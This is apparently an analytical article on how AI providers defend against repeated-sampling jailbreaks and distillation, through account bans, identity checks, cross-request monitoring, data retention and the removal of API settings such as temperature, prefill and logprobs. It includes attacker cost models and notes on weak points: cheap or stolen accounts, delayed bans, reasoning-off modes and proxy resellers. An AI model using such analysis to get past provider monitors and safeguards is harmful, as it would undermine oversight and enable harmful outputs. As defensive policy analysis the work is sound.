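Suppose that p is 0.1% and an attempt costs one cent. The provider flags half of all attempts and bans an account after 20 flags, and a new account costs $10. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Each account then lasts 40 attempts, which adds 25 cents to the price of each one. An average success still takes 1,000 attempts, but they now use up 25 accounts, and the cost rises from $10 to $260. (This is the average over many successes. Someone who wants only one pays about $265, because the last account still has some attempts left.)

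The table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Expected cost of a success |
|---|---|
| No bans | $10 |
| As above | $260 |
| Provider flags 5% of attempts | $35 |
| New account costs $1 | $35 |
| Both of these | $12.50 |
| Ban after 5 flags | $1,010 |
| New account costs $100 | $2,510 |

A monitor that misses nine out of ten requests it should flag helps the attacker exactly as much as a tenfold drop in the price of accounts. If the monitor is poor and accounts are cheap, banning accounts adds only $2.50 to the attacker's cost per successful attack.

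Bans also do little against an attack that usually succeeds within a few attempts. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, as in the hypothetical prefill example, an account that lasts 40 attempts yields about 20 harmful answers at about 52 cents each.

The formula assumes that the ban takes effect immediately. If the ban comes an hour after the twentieth flag and the rate limit is 50 requests a minute, the account gets another 3,000 attempts, and the cost of a success falls from $260 to about $13. With a limit of 1,000 requests a minute, the cost falls to $10.17. A rate limit alone does little against someone with several accounts, but it can make a ban much more effective by limiting how many attempts each account makes before the provider closes it.

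OpenAI usually gives an organisation seven days before ending its access. That is enough time for 504,000 attempts at 50 a minute, although the company also returns errors before then. OpenAI can act faster against a single suspicious user. It may hold back an answer that would normally be streamed piece by piece until extra checks have finished.

### What a new account costs

Identity checks are the most direct way to raise A. For some products, features and models, OpenAI requires a government-issued ID and sometimes a selfie, and it may also require official business documents. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, so an attacker who needed 25 verified accounts would need 25 people's documents. But a customer who fails the check keeps their existing access, so the check protects only the models and features that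 require it.

Anthropic asks for ID more selectively. In April 2026, a spokesperson said it did so in "a small number of cases" where activity suggested fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). Most customers therefore avoid the check, but it works only if Anthropic has already noticed something wrong.

Anthropic has also strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It checks customers before giving them its most sensitive access. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes.

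If limits rise with an account's age and good standing, a banned attacker also loses those higher limits and has to start again with a new account. Distillers lose more, because several newer Claude models can't read reasoning that Anthropic produced for a different, unlinked account. An attacker who uses a stolen API key, however, gets the owner's history and limits, and any ban falls on the owner's account.

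### Attackers who use someone else's account

Some attackers have no account with the provider and instead use another company's chatbot, so the provider sees only that company's traffic. OpenAI sets its rate limits for organisations and projects, not for individual users. It advises businesses to cap what each user can do and to consider a manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap.

If the provider can't tell these users apart, it has to either tolerate the attacker or cut off the whole business. Anthropic addressed this on 20 October 2026 with user profiles. A platform or reseller registers its customers and attaches the right profile to each request, so Anthropic can restrict or ban one customer without affecting the others. The next day, Anthropic added fields that show a platform which of its customers are restricted or banned.

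OpenAI's safety identifiers serve the same purpose. They are optional, but OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, warns developers that requests without an identifier share one identity for the whole account, so a block that one user triggers can affect all of the account's users.

Identifiers are only as reliable as the platform that assigns them. According to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, the platform supplies the details in a profile and Anthropic doesn't verify them. OpenAI tells platforms to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, since the same person could otherwise return under a new identifier. If the platform requires only an email address to register, A may be close to zero, however carefully the provider checks the platform itself. A dishonest reseller could also invent identifiers. The provider's remaining threat is to ban the whole organisation,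 which OpenAI says may follow repeated violations.

### Fake accounts in the tens of thousands

The best public evidence about the supply of accounts comes from distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. It later made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, dated 10 June according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the campaign to Alibaba's Qwen lab.

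| Accused companies | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | about 25,000 | about 28.8 million | about 1,150 |

Anthropic's count had grown by September, when it named seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The campaigns also used stolen credit cards and API keys. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security reports.

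These are accusations by companies against their competitors, but who was behind the campaigns matters less here than the fact that someone could obtain so many accounts. Anthropic found one proxy network, a service that resells access to AI models, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Customers of such a service don't need to create any accounts themselves.

The averages also show that limits on request speed matter little to an attacker with this many accounts. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but if the traffic had been spread evenly, even a limit of one request a minute would have allowed it.

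There is less evidence on how long a jailbreaker's accounts would last. The distillers' individual requests looked like ordinary work, but safety classifiers are designed to catch requests for help with a weapon, so someone who keeps sending them should collect flags much faster. If a jailbreaker's accounts lasted 1,150 attempts each and cost $10 apiece, a success at a p of 0.1% would cost about $19. At 40 attempts per account, it would cost $260.

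The reports also don't give the cost of the accounts. A company that saves months of research by copying a rival can spend far more than most people who want one forbidden answer. But having many accounts would help an attacker even if each were short-lived. With 24,000 accounts and 40 attempts on each, an attacker could make 960,000 attempts, enough for a 62% chance of success when p is one in a million. At $10 each, the accounts would cost $240,000, before any charge for the attempts.

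Late detection also helps more against distillers than against jailbreakers, because stopping a distillation campaign before it finishes reduces the amount of training data it collects. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, although MiniMax had made more than 13 million exchanges by the time Anthropic published its findings. A jailbreaker who needs one answer may have finished long before a monitor recognises the pattern.

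### Recognising an attack across requests

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites repeated sampling as a reason to monitor requests together, because attacks such as Best-of-N jailbreaking become visible only across many requests. Since 9 June 2026, the company has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can analyse them together. It gives no figures for how many attacks this catches or how many harmless customers it flags, so the policy doesn't provide a value for q.

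A monitor can look for similar requests or connected accounts. Google processes some customers' logs into "anonymized shingles" and analyses patterns of use. In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping runs of words or characters. With runs of three words, "why is the sky blue" has three shingles, and adding "today" to the end creates a fourth. The two questions share three of the four shingles, so a program can recognise them as near copies without comparing their meaning.

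Anthropic has used signs such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing to find connected accounts, and it exchanges technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. Attackers adapt to this monitoring, and Anthropic found some campaigns harder to recognise as coordinated than others. The experimental monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* suggests that linking sessions can also help against repeated jailbreaks.

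#### False alarms

Counting flags per account would be unfair to large customers. Suppose a check wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. A developer who sends 1,000 requests a day gets about three false flags in 30 days, so they would almost never reach 20. A platform that sends 100,000 requests a day gets about ten false flags a day and reaches 20 in about two days, even if none of its users is an attacker. The provider could count flags per user instead. If the platform has 10,000 equally active users, each would get a false flag about once every 1,000 days.

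This calculation treats false flags as random, but they will fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack. A security tester might get 20 flags in an afternoon. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that can help by giving approved researchers in sensitive fields broader access.

Even an accurate monitor can make many mistakes when attackers are rare. For example, if a provider has a million honest accounts and 1,000 attackers, a monitor that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts will flag 900 attackers and 1,000 honest customers. Automatic bans would then hit more honest customers than attackers. A human review or an identity check before the ban could correct many of these mistakes, but would give attackers more time.

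Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals in the same period and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, because some people who lose an account by mistake never appeal. The ban total also covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries.

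#### The privacy cost

A provider has to keep some record of both today's request and last week's to compare them. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes one retention period for the Gemini API, and Google Cloud has others for models that customers use through its own platform. Anthropic keeps flagged material from its commercial products for much longer than ordinary records.

| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long |
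|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Safety classifier scores | Up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | Prompts, added context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude and GPT models it designates "Advanced AI" | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

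If a provider keeps scores for a long time, it can count an account's past violations without storing every ordinary conversation. But a single request's score may not show that the request was a slight variation of a hundred others. To detect that, the monitor needs the text or something derived from it, such as shingles (short overlapping snippets), even for requests that looked harmless when they arrived.

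Anthropic's 30-day retention rule most affected customers who had arranged for it to keep none of their data. Unless Anthropic exempts them, they must accept retention to use the covered models, whether they buy access directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Google Cloud, customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 must also let Google share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

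Anthropic has tried to limit the intrusion. By default, its staff can't read the retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can also control the encryption keys.

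These measures reduce the risk of misuse, but a hospital or law firm may still object to another company holding its confidential text for a month. Such a customer can keep its existing terms on Anthropic's less capable models, or ask for an exemption. By default, Google exempts customers who have signed a master agreement from prompt logging on most of its own models. Such exemptions protect the privacy of established customers, but leave the provider with less evidence if an attacker takes over a customer's account.

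## How providers have set these parameters

Account checks don't change the API's settings, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted access to many of those settings, mostly by leaving them out of each new model. The table compares the settings on Anthropic's main models in November 2026 with those on GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, the versions just before GPT-6.2, as described in OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*. "Not documented" means that the guide doesn't mention the setting.

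| Setting | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Rejected unless left at 1 | Unsupported | Accepted |
| Top-p | Rejected unless left at 0.99 | Unsupported | Accepted |
| Top-k | Rejected | Not documented | Not documented |
| Seed | Ignored | Not documented | Not documented |
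| n-completions | Rejected unless 1 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Logprobs | Ignored | Unsupported | Accepted |
| Logit bias | Ignored | Not documented | Not documented |
| Prefill | Rejected | Not documented | Not documented |

The OpenAI entries for n-completions come from the company's general API reference, which states that its newer models reject the setting. Much of the Claude column comes from Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes a service that lets developers send requests written for OpenAI's API to Claude. Anthropic's own request format has no fields for a seed, logprobs, logit bias or several completions.

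Google lets users control more of these settings. Its documentation describes temperature, top-p, top-k and seeds for Gemini models, although some ways of accessing a model don't accept all of them. Google also runs an endpoint for requests in OpenAI's format, and two threads on its developer forum describe problems with early versions of it. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin learned that the endpoint didn't yet return logprobs. In *OpenAI Compatibility not fully implemented?*, a user got an error for sending a seed.

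### Rejected or ignored

An API that rejects a setting returns an error instead of an answer, while one that ignores the setting answers as if the caller had never sent it. Neither gives an attacker control of the setting, but an ignored setting can mislead people who test models.

OpenRouter and Anthropic treat the same settings differently. If a developer sends a temperature of 0 to Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's API, the request fails. The same request succeeds through OpenRouter, which silently ignores the temperature for both Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5. A researcher who used OpenRouter to compare temperatures of 0 and 1 on either model would get both sets of answers at the same temperature, and might conclude that temperature has no effect on jailbreaks.

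An ignored seed can cause a similar mistake. Anthropic's compatibility service accepts a seed but ignores it, so two requests with the same seed are two random draws. Someone who expected identical answers might blame the difference on server noise. The service also lowers any temperature above 1 to 1 without returning an error.

### Anthropic's changes, model by model

Anthropic made these changes when it launched new models and left the settings of its existing models alone.

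| Date | Release | What changed for callers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Could set temperature or top-p, but not both |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Could no longer prefill an answer |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Could no longer change temperature, top-p or top-k from the defaults |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Lost the three sampling settings on Sonnet models too |
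| 20 August 2026 | Version 1.0 of the Python software kit | Could no longer pass the three settings through the kit's standard methods |
| 7 October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Lost prefill and the sampling settings on the cheapest models |

The rule against combining temperature and top-p also applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where Anthropic says that setting both returns an error. The rule would barely have hindered a resampling attacker, who could leave temperature at its default of 1 and loosen top-p.

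In January 2025, Anthropic extended prefill to requests that let the model use tools. It introduced a test version of structured outputs that November, and the feature left testing on 29 January 2026. A week later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without prefill. This order of events fits the practical reason Anthropic gives for removing prefill, since developers already had a replacement for one of its main uses.

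With Haiku 5.5, the restrictions covered Anthropic's whole current range. Haiku 4.5 accepts prefill when reasoning is off, but Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* says that the newer model rejects it even then. So the difficulty of combining prefill with reasoning can't fully explain the removal. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* also says that prefill and the sampling settings return an error.

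These changes come with new models, so a caller can still adjust a restricted setting by going back to an older model. For example, Sonnet 4.6, released 12 days after Opus 4.6, still accepts changes to temperature, even though a note in Anthropic's Ruby SDK says that models released after Opus 4.6 don't support setting top-p. An attacker who goes back to an older model gets a less capable one, and only until Anthropic retires it, as it did with Opus 4.1 in August 2026.

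### OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning

Anthropic's restrictions apply to a model however the caller uses it. OpenAI's depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from their requests unless the effort is "none". Developers can choose "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, so the three settings are never available on those last two. OpenAI lists effort levels from "low" to "max" for GPT-6 Astra.

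The guide doesn't say what happens to a request that includes these parameters. Some earlier models rejected such requests. A developer posting as siva01 on the website of Drupal, a web publishing system, reported an error from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 stating that the model didn't support top-p.

Turning reasoning off may not always restore logprobs. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that requesting logprobs from GPT-5.2 with the reasoning effort set to "none" had worked until a few days earlier, but now consistently failed with a server error. A reply said that one of the logprobs parameters also produced an error on the GPT-5.4 series. These reports concern older models, so the table follows OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.

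OpenAI's rule, unlike Anthropic's, lets a caller regain control of temperature, and possibly logprobs, by turning reasoning off on Terra or Luna. Doing so also removes the model's chance to think about whether the request is harmful. GPT-OSS-120B became much easier to break when Struppek and colleagues forced it to skip its reasoning. The comparison is loose, because that model normally reasons, whereas OpenAI offers "none" as an ordinary mode on Terra and Luna. Still, it would make sense to test a model's refusals separately in the mode that makes these settings available again.

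### What a fixed sampler leaves an attacker

Before Anthropic removed the temperature setting, callers could choose a value between 0 and 1, and the default was 1, so they could make Claude's answers less random than usual but never more random. Fixing the temperature at 1 does not hinder a resampling attacker, who would normally have left it there. It slightly hinders an adaptive attacker, because answers are easier to compare at a temperature near 0, but the attacker can compensate by repeating each prompt.

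Fixing top-p could matter more. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default from 0.999 to 0.99. Callers could still change it back, but they can't on models since Opus 4.7. The invented model from earlier opens with a refusal 99.8% of the time and with agreement 0.2%. At a top-p of 0.999, the refusal token falls just short of the threshold, so the decoder keeps the agreement token as well. At 0.99, the refusal token meets the threshold by itself, and the agreement token's probability drops to zero.

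| Chance of an agreeable opening before the cut-off | With top-p at 0.999 | With top-p at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.05% | 0% | 0% |

For the middle row, if half of the agreeable openings lead to a harmful answer, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success with the old default and no chance with the new one.

The real effect is probably much smaller. The example assumes the outcome depends on a single token, but a harmful answer can begin with neutral words and turn harmful later. Current Claude models also usually reason before they answer, and each attempt produces different reasoning. If the reasoning ends in favour of the request in one attempt out of a thousand, agreement may be the most likely opening on that attempt, and the cut-off won't remove it. An attacker can also reword the prompt to raise the chance of agreement above the threshold.

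### Why the sampling settings went

Anthropic's release notes and migration guides give hardly any reason for removing temperature, top-p and top-k, and none related to security. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical answers on earlier models.

#### Models tuned for one sampler

The most likely explanation is that newer models work best with the sampling settings their developers tuned them for. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers sampled under particular settings. A caller who changes those settings gets a different mix of answers from the one that training improved.

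Small changes also add up over a long answer, as they do over repeated attempts. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a serious slip, at least one slip occurs 1% of the time in a 100-token answer and 39% of the time in 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. A slightly tighter top-p could prevent many of these slips. That fits Anthropic's stated reason for lowering the default in 2025, which was to improve answers and reduce errors when the model uses tools.

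Too little randomness can also make a model's output worse. In its guide to Gemini 3, released in November 2025, Google strongly recommended leaving the temperature at its default of 1, though users could still change it. Google warned that lower values could make the model repeat itself in loops or do worse on difficult mathematics and reasoning. OpenAI's rule fits the same explanation, because it blocks changes to temperature and top-p only when the model reasons.

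Anthropic's Opus 4.7 doesn't reason unless the caller turns reasoning on, but it rejects a changed temperature whether reasoning is on or off. Anthropic may have tuned the model for one sampler in both modes, or may have preferred a single rule because it was easier to maintain and explain.

#### Watermarks

A second possible reason is the watermark that Anthropic now puts in Claude's text. The European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 has done this from launch, and the company is adding marks to older models.

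A text watermark usually relies on randomness in how the model chooses tokens. At each step, some tokens are made slightly more likely according to a secret key, and a detector with the key checks whether the text contains more of them than chance would produce. Suppose the model gives two equally suitable words probabilities of 60% and 40%. Slightly favouring the second will often change which one the model picks. At a temperature of 0.25 the probabilities become 84% and 16%, so the watermark has less influence on the choice, and at 0 the model always picks the first.

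According to Anthropic's documentation, text from six older models, including Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if the caller has changed temperature, top-p or top-k. The warning doesn't apply to the models that reject such changes, so preventing callers from changing these settings makes watermarking more dependable.

Watermarking may have been an extra reason for Anthropic to keep the settings closed, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for closing them. Anthropic removed the settings from Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and didn't announce watermarks in its text until 3 November. The company could have been preparing for a law it knew was coming, but it was also willing to watermark Sonnet 4.6 and accept the gap. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, and still lets developers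 set temperature.

#### Security

Security is least convincing as an explanation for the loss of the temperature setting, since a fixed value of 1 suits an attacker who samples repeatedly. It is more plausible for top-p, because the fixed default may rule out some rare answers. It is also more plausible for prefill, because Anthropic, in its system card for Opus 4.6, treats the absence of prefill as blocking a form of misuse.

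Companies sometimes keep quiet about security measures, so the lack of a stated reason doesn't rule out a security purpose. But Anthropic has been open about the purpose of other restrictions. It said it resumed charging for some refusals in order to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards, and it stated the purpose of its limits on edited conversations in the title of the article announcing them.

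### Preserved thinking

Anthropic places limits on thinking blocks, the encrypted records of Claude's reasoning that developers send back with each new turn. It calls these limits preserved thinking and says they are meant to make distillation harder.

Under the new rule, a thinking block remains valid only if everything before it stays the same, including the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, gets an answer with a thinking block, and then asks about sunsets. The second question comes after the block, so the request goes through. If the developer's software also changes the first question to ask about the sea, the block no longer matches its history and the API returns an error. Having the API drop the block avoids the error but can use considerably more output tokens.

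Anthropic also restricts which models can read another model's thinking blocks. For instance, Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the API leaves it out, without returning an error, when a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5. If the conversation moves back, Fable 5.1 can read the blocks again. Anthropic says that limiting how reasoning passes from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards is another measure against distillation.

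Anthropic also ties encrypted reasoning blocks from several models to accounts, partly so that a leaked transcript doesn't expose private information in the reasoning. An account is an organisation on Anthropic's own platform, an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, or a project on Google's managed version of Claude, so buying access through Amazon or Google doesn't avoid the rules.

#### New accounts first

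Anthropic introduced the check for edited conversations based on whether an account was created before or after the start of 31 August 2026, the day before it launched Fable 5.1.

| Model | Launch | Accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Applies | Doesn't apply |
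| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Applies | Applies |

Anthropic applied the rule to new accounts first, which spared established customers, whose software was more likely to depend on editing conversations. On 14 September, it gave those customers a way to see which of their requests would fail the check while the requests still worked. Eight weeks later, Fable 5.2 enforced the rule for everyone.

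Dividing customers by account age also affects how easily an attacker can recover from a ban. If Anthropic closes an account opened before 31 August, its owner can't get the same freedom on Fable 5.1 by opening a new one. They would have to find another account from before that date, which is presumably harder to get. On Fable 5.2, older accounts don't have this advantage.

Preserved thinking does little against repeated sampling because each attempt is normally a new conversation, with no earlier reasoning to protect and nothing for the check to compare. An attack that builds up over several turns can also pass the check if it only adds messages.

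## What legitimate users lose when a setting is closed

Most customers use these settings for ordinary work. They lose less when a provider closes a setting if an alternative does the same job well. Some benefits researchers measured on older models have also shrunk, because newer models make fewer mistakes that customers could use the settings to catch.

### Temperature and repeated answers

A high temperature helps someone who wants ten different slogans, so fixing Claude's temperature at 1 does little harm to this use. Callers have lost only the lower values, which made answers more predictable. They can ask for a plain, standard answer in the prompt, but the wording can still vary from one call to the next.

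Users can also catch mistakes by comparing repeated answers. In majority voting, or self-consistency, a program asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. This works if the right answers agree and the wrong ones are scattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result in which voting over 40 answers raised the score of PaLM 540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school math problems.

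The gains on newer models are much smaller. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, combined 15 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro on a harder mathematics test. This raised the score from 98% to 99.6% but used about 15 times as many tokens. On a general knowledge test, combining 20 answers from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite added 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct answer out of 250.

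Voting over several answers helps less when models reason first, because they make fewer errors to begin with. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared eight open-weight models on the same mathematics test. Voting over eight answers instead of using one raised scores by 1.1 points for models that reasoned first and 3.5 points for the others. It removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

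Voting can also make results worse. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over 15 answers is right only 21% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this kind of failure in small models on hard science problems. Reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same mistake. When Althoubi turned on reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chance that two wrong answers to the same mathematics problem matched rose from 38% to 51%.

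Semantic entropy uses disagreement between answers as a warning. As *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes it, a program draws several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

H = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If ten answers all agree, H is zero. If they split five, three and two, H is about 1.5 bits, and the user should check the answer. The method misses a model that confidently repeats the same mistake. In an earlier study that Althoubi cites, semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing at detecting such errors, though it detected inconsistent ones well.

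Neither method needs the caller to control temperature, as long as the provider's fixed value is well above zero. Without n-completions, a developer can send separate requests and avoid much of the extra cost through caching. A defence that always returned the same answer to the same request would do more damage, because repeating a request would then provide no new information.

### Logprobs as a measure of confidence

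A company that sorts complaints automatically may want the model to sort the clear cases and pass the rest to staff. Logprobs provide a confidence score for this at almost no extra cost. The obvious substitute is to prompt the model to rate its confidence.

Stated confidence used to be a poor substitute for logprobs, but Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that it has improved. Hsiao told models that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. In tests on rating summaries, logprobs worked better for the more subjective qualities on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence did better on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The comparison covers only these four models, since few leading models still return logprobs. Arguing for both answers also uses more output tokens than reading a probability.

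Stated confidence is more reliable in some models than in others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, but 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Cheap models are the natural choice for sorting large numbers of messages, so stated confidence may be the weakest substitute where companies most need one.

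Logprobs can be a misleading measure of confidence on reasoning models. Althoubi found that on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a high probability for an answer could indicate that it was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. Althoubi also tested 280 combinations of model, benchmark and confidence-weighted voting method, some of which used logprobs, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

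#### Too few thresholds

Even accurate stated confidence can be too coarse to use. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so a company that wants to automate 70% of its decisions may find that it can choose only 58% or 90%. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, counted the levels that different methods offered on yes-or-no questions:

| Confidence score | Requests per case | Number of levels |
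|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 1 | 6 (median) |
| Logprobs for "yes" and "no", rescaled | 1 | 46 to 91 |
| Ten separate questions, combined by a trained formula | 10 | 228 (median) |

The logprob figures come from only two models because the other seven didn't return logprobs. Asking for confidence to three decimal places made the ranking of cases worse in all six tests.

Combining ten questions gives the finest control but costs about ten times as much. At a tenth of a cent per request, sorting a million messages would cost $10,000 instead of $1,000. The extra questions often didn't improve the ranking, and they sometimes made it worse on strong models.

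The best confidence score may need both the model's stated confidence and its logprobs. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a method that asks Qwen3 32B for its confidence, then uses logprobs to average over the digits it might have written. This method ranked cases better than either signal alone, though only slightly better than stated confidence.

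Replacing logprobs with repeated questions can also make an honest customer look more like an attacker. A company that moderates abusive posts would send ten questions about each one, which a monitor might mistake for a resampling attack.

### Detecting silent model changes

Logprobs also let customers check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. They averaged the logprobs over many requests to reduce server noise, then compared the averages over time. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training.

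Researchers monitored 189 API endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* they developed a test that detects model changes from the output text alone. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 0, server noise makes the model alternate between them. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one token starts to dominate the outputs.

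Over 23 days, this test found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were going to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

The table compares the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The detection score is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

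| Test | What it needs | Cost per year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | Logprobs | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Nearly tied tokens | Temperature at or near 0 | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics questions | Low temperature (0.1) | $332 | 0.88 |
| Comparison of longer texts | Ordinary answers at a temperature of 1 | $146 | 0.67 |

The second row comes from the later study, which used a somewhat different set of models and changes, so small differences mean little. But the table shows that the best substitute for logprobs depends on the temperature setting, which providers have also been closing. On a model that returns no logprobs and runs only at a temperature of 1, the last test is the only one in the table that a customer can run as designed. It costs about a thousand times as much as the logprob test and misses far more changes. Hidden reasoning can also defeat the test for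 tied tokens, because the customer can't see the first token the model writes.

### Prefill

Anthropic once told developers that "a little prefilling goes a long way". Prefilling a bracket only starts an answer in JSON, and the model can still make a mistake later. The feature that replaced prefilling for data formats is better in this respect because, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, it makes the whole answer follow a schema.

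Structured outputs produce JSON, so developers who used prefill to start an answer in XML or to keep a character's voice consistent in role-play now have to rely on instructions. The risks of structured outputs also remain.

Prefill is harder to replace when resuming interrupted text. If a connection fails halfway through a long report, a developer can paste the unfinished text into a new message and ask the model to continue. But the model then starts a new answer, so it may repeat a sentence or add an introduction where the two parts meet. With prefill, it would continue from the last word.

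### Seeds and rate limits

A seed helps a developer reproduce a fault. If a fault appears in one answer out of 200, a developer without a seed needs 200 attempts on average to see it again. After a repair, the developer needs about 600 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the fault has become rarer. A working seed could reproduce the original fault in one attempt, but server noise has always prevented a guarantee of this for hosted models.

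Developers can save every answer as evidence of a fault, but they can't use the saved answers to reproduce it. Researchers can report the spread of results over many runs instead of relying on one repeatable result. They can also get exact repetition by running an open-weight model on software that removes the variation caused by batching, but they can't learn anything about a hosted model this way.

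Temperature 0 had a similar use in research. Sun and colleagues used it for all nine of their models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Their study can't be repeated with the same settings on Haiku 5.5, which rejects temperature 0.

High rate limits matter to customers with a lot of text to process. Classifying a million documents takes just over four hours at 4,000 requests a minute, but two weeks at 50. A batch service can replace a high limit for customers who can wait, but not for a support chatbot that thousands of people write to at once. Limits on live requests therefore hurt busy online services more than archives and research projects.

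### Developers' experience of the removals

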